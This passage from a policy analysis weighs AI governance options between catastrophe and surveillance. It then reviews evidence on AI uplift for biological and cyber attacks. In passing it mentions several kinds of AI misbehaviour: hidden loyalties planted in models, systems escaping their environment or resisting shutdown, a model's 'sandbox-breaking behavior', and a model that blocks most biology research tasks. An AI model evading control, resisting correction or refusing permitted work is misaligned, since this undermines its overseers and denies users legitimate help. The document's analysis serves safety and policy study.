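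A single AI project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help defending them. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it had enough staff and buildings, thieves could have as many ways in as they would at several companies.

The danger of concentrated power is clearer. With no rival projects, fewer outside experts could expose misconduct or find a hidden loyalty. No competitor would force the project to sell its best systems to the public, so everyone else would have weaker AI. The project would also probably work more closely with the government, since officials wouldn't have to divide their attention among several companies. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide what happened next for the whole world, including whether to share its power. The researchers call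 this speculative. If it happened, the world could come under something like Caplan's single government without anyone having agreed to create one.

Supporters of a central project can reply that its designers could build in checks. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them. The law could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media, and require it to publish its risk analyses. A stricter design would limit it to training the underlying model. For an international project, researchers at Forethought have considered an "Intelsat model", which would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure and give members votes. It is named after the satellite organization that the United States and its partners founded in 1964.

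Forethought thinks such checks would be less reliable than competition. A company that stops selling its best product loses customers to its rivals, whereas a central project could change its policy, and a very powerful one might ignore the rules. Forethought's best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, but it considers the question very unclear. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of centralization, still concedes that decentralized development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

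Competition among companies also does little to stop a coup by the government. If five companies supplied an army with AI systems that obeyed only the president, they might all be unable to stop him from using it to seize power. Much would depend on whether the companies had built in limits on the orders those systems would accept.

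## The case for a narrow path between the two

Limits on the orders an AI system will accept could help stop a coup, but they would not stop a terrorist using a system without them. Advocates of the narrow path think that every control leaves some threats unaddressed, but that a society can combine enough controls to make both catastrophe and dystopia unlikely.

Some people fear that a disaster would lead to tyranny, and Suleyman and Bhaskar extend this fear to a series of smaller accidents and attacks. This gives even people who care only about liberty a reason to want moderate controls early. People who care only about preventing mass murder also have a reason to want courts and auditors, because citizens are more likely to evade or sabotage controls they consider illegitimate.

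### Many weak controls or one strong one

In the earlier example of ten million people with a dangerous capability, a government has to stop 99 in 100 attempts. A single surveillance system that reliable would have to monitor almost everything. But the failure rates of independent controls multiply, as in the case for nonproliferation, so four controls that each stop only 70% of attempts would together let through 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Since each control can miss 30% of attempts, none has to watch everybody. With a hundred million people, six such controls would be enough.

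Here too the layers may not be independent. Suppose that anyone who gets past one control is unusually skilled and has an even chance against each of the other three. About 3.8% of attempts would then succeed (0.3 × 0.5³), nearly four times the target. This is a good reason to combine measures that take different skills to defeat, such as engineering, law and professional ethics, as Suleyman and Bhaskar do in their ten steps. They picture the steps as concentric circles around the technology and write that "each alone is insufficient".

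### Technical safety and audits

The innermost step is a research programme on AI safety and biosafety as ambitious as the Apollo moon landings. It would improve the physical isolation of dangerous work and try to develop a reliable off switch. The programme mainly guards against catastrophic accidents. It would be expensive but restrict liberty very little, though whoever holds the off switch would have power over everyone who depends on the system. Suleyman and Bhaskar admit that nobody knows how to build such a switch for technologies that are widely distributed and might resist being shut down.

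The next step is audits, which let outsiders verify that a system is safe and that nobody has tampered with it. Audits can guard against both dangers, because inspectors who test whether a model could help make a pathogen can also look for hidden loyalties that would help someone seize power. Suleyman and Bhaskar would start with fairly unintrusive work, such as tracking important training data sets, research publications and public reports of harm. Developers would lose some secrecy, but audits would have little effect on users' privacy unless the auditors read their conversations.

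Know-your-customer checks are more intrusive. Banks must verify a customer's identity before opening an account, and Suleyman and Bhaskar want similar checks at companies that let other people's software use their AI models. Someone who wanted to build a laboratory assistant on a powerful model would have to prove their identity, and perhaps explain what the assistant was for. If the assistant then sent the model questions about how to make a virus more contagious, the company would know whom to cut off or report.

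These checks guard against catastrophe but reduce anonymity. A dissident might reasonably hesitate to give their name to a company that also records their questions, and a cautious company might turn away lawful customers who are expensive to check. These problems would be much smaller if only dangerous capabilities required identification. The checks also work only while the dangerous capability stays on a company's servers.

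Suleyman and Bhaskar would also screen all DNA synthesis for dangerous sequences. They think this would greatly reduce biological risk without unduly restricting civil liberties, which seems right for orders sent to commercial suppliers. Few people order synthetic DNA, and the supplier examines a genetic sequence rather than anyone's opinions or movements. A scientist with a good reason to order a dangerous sequence might face a delay and some questions.

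A synthesizer in someone's garage is harder to control because its owner doesn't order sequences from a supplier. Either the machine has to block dangerous sequences itself, or officials have to monitor its owner. The first option is far better for liberty, and it fits a later step in which governments would license the makers of the most advanced synthesizers. But it works only if owners can't modify their machines and there are no unlicensed machines.

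### Choke points that buy time

Safety research and audits take time to develop, so the third step is to slow the technology. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, which depended on foreign suppliers for them. Suleyman and Bhaskar take this as evidence that governments can slow the technology for a while, at least in some areas. They also name cloud computing as a choke point, because six large companies dominate it.

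Supporters of a narrow path want to delay the spread of dangerous AI capabilities and use the time to test off switches, develop defences, pass laws and form alliances. Suppose a dangerous capability would normally spread in one year, while the defences against it take three. People would be exposed for two years. An 18-month delay would reduce this to six months, provided that work on the defences continued at full speed. If governments slowed this work because the danger seemed further away, the delay might gain nothing.

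Choke points guard against catastrophe, and they restrict ordinary citizens less than know-your-customer checks do, because they mostly affect a few large companies. But they give power to whoever controls the supply, and people in an excluded country lose access to useful as well as dangerous technology. They may also make the later step of international agreement harder, because a government that has just lost its chips has less reason to let foreign inspectors in. Suleyman and Bhaskar compare the American export controls to a declaration of war on China, yet they insist that safety is impossible without working with one's adversaries.

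### Developers, companies and governments

The fourth step is for critics of technology to help build it, so that they can change designs rather than only comment on them. This could guard against either proliferation or surveillance-based control, depending on what the critics worry about. It restricts nobody's liberty, though critics may lose some independence once a developer pays their salary.

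The fifth step is to change companies so that pursuing profit also promotes safety. Suleyman and Bhaskar favour hybrid companies that have a social purpose as well as shareholders. Such a company might reduce the risk of catastrophe by holding back an unsafe product, or of dystopia by refusing to help a government spy on its citizens. Investors would lose some control over their money. Suleyman and Bhaskar concede that hybrids are very hard to run, partly because accountability is less clear than in an ordinary shareholder company.

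The sixth step, which gives governments the largest role, comes closest to surveillance-based control. Governments would monitor technical progress, build and own some technology themselves, and let only certified developers produce the most sophisticated AI systems, synthesizers and quantum computers. To keep a licence, a developer would have to assess risks, keep records and closely monitor how customers use its products. These powers guard against catastrophe, but people would lose the freedom to build advanced systems without permission. Howard's objection that licensing widens the gap between a few developers and everyone else applies fully here.

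The same step includes measures against concentrated wealth. Suleyman and Bhaskar report that the United States taxes labour at an average of 25% but equipment and software at 5%, so a company can save tax by replacing workers with machines. They would shift some of the tax burden to capital, and they also consider paying the public a fixed share of large companies' value. This could preserve some of the bargaining power that people would lose under the intelligence curse described above, although citizens who live on a dividend still depend on whoever pays it.

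### Treaties, culture and public pressure

The seventh step extends the controls across borders. Suleyman and Bhaskar would start with an international AI Audit Authority that would not regulate, build or control the technology itself. It could help expose a dangerous project in a country whose government was too weak or complicit to stop it. Its narrow role also guards against the world government that Caplan feared. States would give up some secrecy and sovereignty, but individuals would lose very little.

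The eighth step is a change in culture. Companies would disclose their failures, which they rarely do now when a failure involves safety or privacy. Researchers would stop treating publication as the default and would think through the consequences before building or publishing anything. Suleyman and Bhaskar want scientists to have an equivalent of the Hippocratic oath. Sharing failures helps against both horns of the dilemma, while withholding results guards against catastrophe but limits some scientific freedom. Letting researchers decide what to withhold threatens liberty much less than censorship does, but it does not stop a researcher who disagrees that a result should be withheld.

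Public movements are the ninth step. Suleyman and Bhaskar complain that people often write about what "we" should do with technology although no organized "we" exists. They suggest citizens' assemblies as one way to involve the public. Of the ten steps, this one protects best against dystopia, because popular pressure can make both companies and governments answer for how they use their powers. Such pressure does not itself restrict liberty, but a frightened public might demand the surveillance that the pressure was supposed to prevent.

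The tenth step is to make the others work together. It guards against both open proliferation and surveillance-based control, and it restricts liberty as much as the whole package does. A government that adopted the licences and identity checks but neglected the audits and assemblies would have built part of a police state. If it adopted only the audits and assemblies, it would have good reports on dangers that nobody had the power to stop.

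### Impossible and necessary

The first chapter of *The Coming Wave* is titled "Containment is not possible" and the thirteenth "Containment must be possible". The first title is a judgement about history and the present. Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that people have resisted new technologies many times, but that the technologies have always spread in the end because people wanted them. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, partly because they are expensive and complex. Treaties have also limited biological weapons, chemical weapons and ozone-depleting gases, but each covered something specific, and none stopped a general-purpose technology. The book concludes that containing the new technologies is impossible "in our current world".

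The second title expresses a need. If the alternatives are catastrophe and dystopia, people have to change the world until containment becomes possible, and the ten steps are meant to do that. The titles don't contradict each other, but needing containment is no evidence that we can achieve it.

The two chapters also set different standards. The historical argument is about completely stopping a wave of technology, while the later chapter describes containment as a set of guardrails. A technology is contained in this weaker sense if people understand and manage the ways it fails, and its governance improves as fast as its capabilities. Cars have spread everywhere, yet licences, crash tests and seat belts make them much less deadly. The weaker goal is more attainable, but it works best for technologies that fail often and on a small scale, because people could not learn to manage engineered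 pandemics through repeated failures.

### A strong state and a strong society

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson offer a model for this kind of balance in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to stop people from dominating each other, and a society strong enough to control the state. People live with violence or under oppressive customs if the state is too weak, and under a despot if society is too weak. In the corridor between these outcomes, state and society keep each other in check and both grow stronger. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place.

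On this model, the narrow path depends on a balance between the state's power and society's ability to check it, so it is not simply a midpoint between openness and closure. A government with moderate powers could still become a tyranny if its population were passive, and one with considerable powers might be safe if courts, journalists and voters had grown just as capable. Whenever a state gains a new way to inspect AI companies, citizens therefore need a new way to oversee the inspectors. Doing this quickly is difficult, because the societies in the book often took centuries to develop this balance.

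Suleyman and Bhaskar also compare contained technology to liberal democracy, an equilibrium that people must keep maintaining. But they add that humanity must walk the narrow path forever and that one misstep is enough to fall off. Taken literally, this makes the path very hard to stay on, because small risks accumulate. If each year carried a 1% chance of a fatal misstep, the chance of surviving a century would be about 37%. To raise it to 90%, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.1%. The case for the path is much stronger if most mistakes can be corrected, as they usually can in a democracy. This is one reason to build resilience alongside the controls.

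### Harris, ControlAI and Amodei

Harris proposes smaller first steps against each danger. He would counter chaos by restricting manipulative AI companions for children and holding developers liable for defective products. He would counter dystopia with a worldwide campaign against pervasive surveillance and with whistleblower protections that let employees report a danger without giving up their shares in the company. These measures would restrict liberty very little, but they are far too weak to stop a determined terrorist, and the rule on companions has almost nothing to do with mass harm.

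Harris relies more on what he calls common knowledge. Developers keep racing partly because each believes somebody else will build the technology anyway. He thinks that if everyone knew the present course was dangerous, and knew that everyone else knew it, the rational choice would be to look for another one together. Common knowledge could be enough if each developer would gladly hold back as long as the others did. But if each would rather race ahead while the others held back, knowing the danger would not stop them, and it would take inspections and penalties to do so. Harris's own example of nuclear testing supports this, since he credits monitoring and enforcement as well as clarity about the harm. He grants that AI is a much harder problem.

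The campaign group ControlAI took a stricter approach in *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan with three phases. In the first, governments would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. They would license advanced AI development, limit computing power, and prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of the environment they run in. In the second, international institutions would keep the arrangement stable so that rival states did not abandon it. People would develop transformative AI only in the third phase, once scientists had shown how to keep it under control.

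ControlAI's plan is closer to MIRI's proposed halt than to Suleyman's ten steps, because it is mainly about systems that escape human control. Its restrictions would fall on developers, and most people could go on using ordinary AI. But a twenty-year prohibition needs authorities strong enough to enforce it everywhere, so the plan needs the checks on state power in Suleyman's outer circles at least as much as his own plan does.

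In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes how remedies for the risks of AI can conflict. Building AI carefully takes time, but democracies that slow down may fall behind authoritarian rivals. Democracies may need powerful AI to defend themselves, but their own governments could turn it against their citizens. A terrorist might use AI to kill millions with a biological weapon, but an overreaction to that danger could produce a surveillance state. On the military dilemma, Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He rules out domestic mass surveillance in particular.

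The essay also warns of a painful transition for workers and discusses progressive taxes, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*. Its discussion of taxes parallels Suleyman's proposals on capital.

The conflicts Amodei describes make the narrow path look more like a series of trade-offs than a list of steps. Extra safety testing, for example, might reduce the chance of an accident but increase the chance that a dictatorship wins the AI race. Some measures avoid this conflict, such as screening DNA orders, which does not slow a democracy's AI research or reveal citizens' opinions to its government. It makes sense to begin with measures of that kind. Amodei has since gone further, calling in November 2026 for mandatory government checks and the power to block the release of dangerous models, according to 72news.ru's *Директор Microsoft Сулейман призвал остановить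 разработку неуправляемого ИИ* (2026).

### Suleyman at Microsoft

Suleyman's more recent proposals are mostly about what his own company should build. Until October 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI prevented it from pursuing AGI independently. The next month he announced a new superintelligence team and published an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), on what kind of AI the world really wants. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reports that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability, and quotes Suleyman as telling him, "We cannot just accelerate at all costs."

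In his January 2026 post, Suleyman argued that the industry was putting alignment (making AI systems share human values and act in people's interests) before containment. NDTV Profit quotes his view that alignment without enforceable limits amounts to "asking nicely". In a later interview, described in TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*, he said developers should restrict a system's autonomy, choose which tools it can use and keep it inside its intended environment. In these statements he uses "containment" to mean limiting an AI system, whereas he had earlier used it to mean limiting a technology's spread.

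The most detailed version is Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), which the company published as a draft in September. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) lists the Code's main rules. Microsoft's models must accept any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They may not set their own goals, give themselves more access, hide their actions from auditors or continue after their authorization expires. If a model can only finish a task by breaking a rule, it should fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. TecnoAndroid reports that the Code also calls for independent checks, thresholds based on training compute, and communication between models that people can understand.

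Other rules address both dangers. The models must not help with biological or nuclear weapons or with mass surveillance of civilians, and neither customers nor users can override these prohibitions. But Help Net Security also reports that Microsoft expects some authorized organizations, including ones in public safety and national security, to need capabilities that ordinary settings do not allow. These customers are the most able to build a surveillance state, so it matters a great deal whether Microsoft would ever relax the surveillance rule for them.

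Even a perfect code would apply only to one company's models, and Microsoft had not yet trained any models on the draft. It planned to revise the text after a public consultation and use it from 2027. To go beyond one company, Suleyman wants laboratories to coordinate. He told Fortune's Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that this means disclosing to "responsible third parties" how capable their models are. He also named several obstacles to placing permanent evaluators inside companies, the first being finding a neutral evaluator.

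Suleyman went further in an interview with Axios on 30 November 2026. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quotes him as saying that "if we can’t align it we should not build it", and that developers should then stop entirely. He had made a similar pledge in December 2025, according to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*.

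This is hard to reconcile with Suleyman's book, which argues that commercial and strategic incentives are too strong for any company to give up such technology alone. Microsoft faces those incentives too. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith, 2026) notes that Suleyman calls AI that improves AI a dangerous capability while his company races to develop frontier AI and adds AI agents to Windows. If the book is right about the incentives, a promise to stop will be most credible when governments can make every competitor stop as well.

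## Does wider access to AI put mass destruction within reach of small groups?

A government would need good evidence of danger to justify making every AI developer stop. Much of that evidence concerns premise 2 of the dilemma, that at some level of capability a few of the many users can cause mass harm. Researchers test this premise by measuring uplift, which is how much AI raises a person's success at a harmful task compared with working without it. Biology matters most because an engineered disease is the most likely example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability. Cyberattacks are easier to measure, but they seldom kill anyone.

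### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial of uplift in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had access to a well-equipped laboratory. Of these, 77 were randomly chosen to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received goals but no instructions. The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a harmless virus used in gene therapy.

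Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. More of the AI group kept cells growing (about 69%, compared with 55% of the others), and they got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have slightly reduced people's chances of success, or it might have more than doubled them. Because this analysis wasn't planned in advance, it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*,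 a summary by the organization that ran the trial, expresses "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It was planned on the expectation that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. The actual rates were far lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, as a terrorist would, which makes the results more reassuring. But they were beginners with four hours of training in how to use AI, and their models were more than a year old by late 2026, which makes the results less reassuring. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

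### Why the novices failed

Newer models could help novices a great deal if the novices failed because the models gave bad advice, but might not help much if they failed because they were clumsy. To investigate the cause, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organization RAND.

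One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a collection, which a person can do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials, the original study counted 56 as choosing correctly because their orders included the right pieces. But according to the notebooks, only 29 had used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the manual stage was perhaps 12 in 29 (41%) rather than 12 in 56 (21%). Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people.

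If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate covers only one task, and it is probably too high, since people who could tell good advice from bad may also have been better with their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues examined the advice that 2026 models give, but nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of whether novices can use that advice.

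Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that lack of practice is a weak defence because the simplest route to a biological attack needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher.

The uplift is much larger on computer-based biology tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours to work on difficult problems from eight sets of tests. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The study had only 57 participants, and accuracy without AI was low. The blogger thinkingaides, in *Novice Uplift?*,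 puts it at about 5%, compared with 17% with AI. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were getting less out of them than they could.

AI agents may not need a skilled person for much of this work. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that combine biology and programming, leading models match or exceed human experts. One model also wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully assembled DNA. Robots could reduce the need for manual skill, but they are expensive and located in identifiable laboratories, which governments can supervise much more easily than chatbot conversations.

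### Who gains the most

Trained people may gain more from AI than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, suggests that users with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. The known cases of suspected misuse fit this. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked researchers whose work could have supported biological weapons. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, citing The Guardian, reports five such cases. In one, the researchers were planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, which legitimate laboratories also study to prepare for pandemics. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, told The Guardian that in cases like these AI amplifies existing expertise.

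If only trained people benefit much from AI, the "many" in premise 2 are the millions who have studied biology, a much smaller group to watch than the general public. But they are also the people most likely to succeed without AI, so a modest uplift for them could add more danger than a large uplift for people who would still fail.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons when deciding whether its models are safe to release. Under the company's policy, quoted in the summary *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. CB-1 covers weapons that already exist, and CB-2 covers the development of new ones.

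According to its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July 2026 and later did the same with Sonnet 5.5. This can be consistent with the laboratory trial, despite the apparent conflict, because the models are newer and CB-1 requires only that a model give significant help, not that the person succeed. A company may also treat a model as dangerous because it cannot rule the danger out.

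The company has not yet found that any model passes CB-2. In June 2026 it said that this judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the test results behind that conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Small teams of experts had 16 hours to work on stand-in problems, including one about viruses that infect only bacteria. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overrating the originality of its ideas. The model seems to make experts much faster at reading and calculation without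 improving their judgement much.

Anthropic also reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the old wording concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the new one, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold sounds harder to meet. If a developer raises its thresholds as its models improve, the thresholds stop working as a warning. Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the tests, because the judgement on the earlier Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on labour-intensive evaluations, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*.

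Even a large measured uplift would not raise the danger by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Presumably they expected other obstacles to remain, such as a lack of materials or of any wish to use them. Doubling the risk of an engineered pandemic would still be very bad.

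### Attacks on computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can take over simulated company networks by themselves. Its main test has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' exercises.

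A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed the test in 6 of 10 attempts and a second test, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first test in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could be luck, but both models exceeded the trend AISI had estimated in February, in which the length of task models could complete reliably doubled every 4.7 months.

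The simulated networks are easier targets than most real ones because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems. The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that models can do more, though OpenAI's agents had the computing resources of a large developer.

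On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*). In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, this level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. Because OpenAI was judging its own product, the classification is weaker evidence than an outside test, though it does concern well-protected systems.

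Some sceptics think the developers exaggerate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites the sceptics' argument that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was less exceptional than the company claimed, because GPT-5.5 equalled it on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's marketing, but it offers little comfort to anyone worried about proliferation, because it means two companies had the capability within weeks of each other.

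The cyber evidence supports a weaker claim than premise 2. Small groups can probably now attack more companies, and do so with less skill, and some of those attacks could shut down hospitals or factories. None of these tests involved anything close to mass death, which would probably require attackers to cut off power or water across a large region for weeks.

### What defenders have gained

Defenders have the same models, and some have used them well. Mozilla has searched its Firefox browser for bugs with successive Claude models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, who says each round has left "fewer, subtler bugs to find", which suggests that Mozilla is running out of flaws to find. But he also says that Mythos 5.2 scored roughly twice as high as its predecessor on measures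 of bug discovery, so a better model can apparently still find many flaws that the last one missed.

According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. He called this typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. The total shows how much defenders can repair, but also how many openings a well-funded AI company had left for attackers.

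### When better tools help attackers

The offence-defence balance compares how much attackers and defenders must each invest to succeed. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied how this balance changes when both sides invest more. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarizes their result for cybersecurity, extra investment tends to help attackers when total investment is low and defenders when it is high.

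In a simple model, improving attackers' and defenders' tools equally first raises and then lowers the number of software flaws that attackers can use. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability q. Defenders repair every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they find and the defenders miss. The expected number of usable flaws is 100 × q × (1 − q). This is 9 when the tools find 10% of flaws, 25 when they find half, 9 again when they find 90%, and about 1 when they find 99%.

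The last few flaws still matter, since an attacker may need only one. At 99%, the chance that at least one usable flaw remains is about 63%, and at 99.9% it is about 10%. Real defenders may do better than in this model, because two people with the same tool tend to find the same flaws and maintainers can get the tool before attackers do.

Slow installation, which limited the gains in the earlier patching example, changes the result here too. If u is the share of computers that install the repairs, the average computer has 100 × q × (1 − qu) usable flaws. When 80% install them, the number of usable flaws peaks at about 31 as the tools improve, and is still 20 when they find everything. When fewer than half install them, the number never falls, so every improvement in the tools helps attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* also points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes companies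 invest in defence. The same AI could therefore make Firefox safer while making an old waterworks easier to attack.

This is a good reason not to look for a single answer to whether AI favours attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that such answers are probably not very useful, because the goal is to shift the balance towards defence wherever it starts. In the model, paying neglected organizations to install updates shifts it towards defence.

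### Updates and vaccines

Defenders have two advantages in software that they lack in biology. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and knowing about them prompts programmers to fix them. A company can also send the fix to hundreds of millions of computers within days. Protecting people from a new virus takes longer, because someone has to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were unusually fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval in Britain, and most of the world waited longer.

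A disease can spread a long way in that time. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infections and doubles every week. After 14 weeks there are about 1.6 million cases, and after 20 weeks about 105 million. A real outbreak would slow as people stayed at home or became immune, but the example shows how many more infections a six-week delay can allow.

A defender with a better model may still be unable to counter an attacker with a weaker one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biology already favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage. One study is limited evidence for such an important claim, though the claim fits what is known about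 vaccines.

The exceptions are defences that work before anyone has identified the disease, such as the clean indoor air in Buterin's scenario. Faster research could also help. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to speed up work on vaccines, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab has only just begun, so it is not yet evidence that defenders are catching up.

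### The right comparison for open models

To decide whether to restrict a particular model, a government also needs to know its marginal risk, which is the danger its release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open weights by marginal risk, but found that the research available then was insufficient to measure it for threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

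*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists their six steps. An analyst first specifies the threat, for example a biology graduate trying to make a known pathogen. The analyst then estimates how likely that person is to succeed without the open model and how well existing defences would stop them. The last three steps are to look for evidence of the risk the model adds, assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

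Hong and colleagues' trial comes close to doing the fourth step for novices. The comparison group had the internet, and the models had no safety filters, much like open models whose users have removed the safeguards. The trial did not compare open models with closed ones. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, so in 2025 an equally capable open model might have added little. It would add more if closed models got better at refusing, and that may be happening. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's widely available Fable model now blocks most biology research tasks.

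The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically measure models against such baselines. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that its open model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure indicates how the model responds to ordinary users, but not what a determined attacker could do by retraining it. The company also ran a small uplift trial against Kimi K3, an open model already available for download. This is the right kind of comparison, but the trial involved no laboratory work.

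Assessing models by their marginal risk has a weakness, because every release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose each of ten successive open models makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the one before. Each looks acceptable, but together they multiply the chance of success by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A regulator therefore also needs a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of the models existed. How soon open models reach a dangerous level determines how long that baseline can guide policy.

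### Results that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would repeat the laboratory trial with current models and add a group of biology graduates. It would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2% at the usual 5% significance level. If graduates with AI rarely finished even with a laboratory provided, premise 2 would look weak for biology. If a third of them finished and very few did without AI, premise 2 would be hard to dismiss, and the remaining protection would be control of materials and equipment. The trial should also compare open models with closed ones with their safeguards on, because that difference is what a ban on open weights could prevent.

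Researchers need cyberattack tests in which both attackers and defenders have AI. AISI is already adding active defences to its simulated networks. The most informative result would be how often an attacker still succeeds against a typical organization, with ordinary staff and partly updated software. Insurers and police could add records of real attacks. If small groups using AI caused a growing share of serious damage even after updates became available, defence would be losing. If the damage rose for a year or two and then fell as organizations caught up, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's result would suggest, the case for resilience would be much stronger.

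## Can the spread of AI capabilities be slowed, and for how long?

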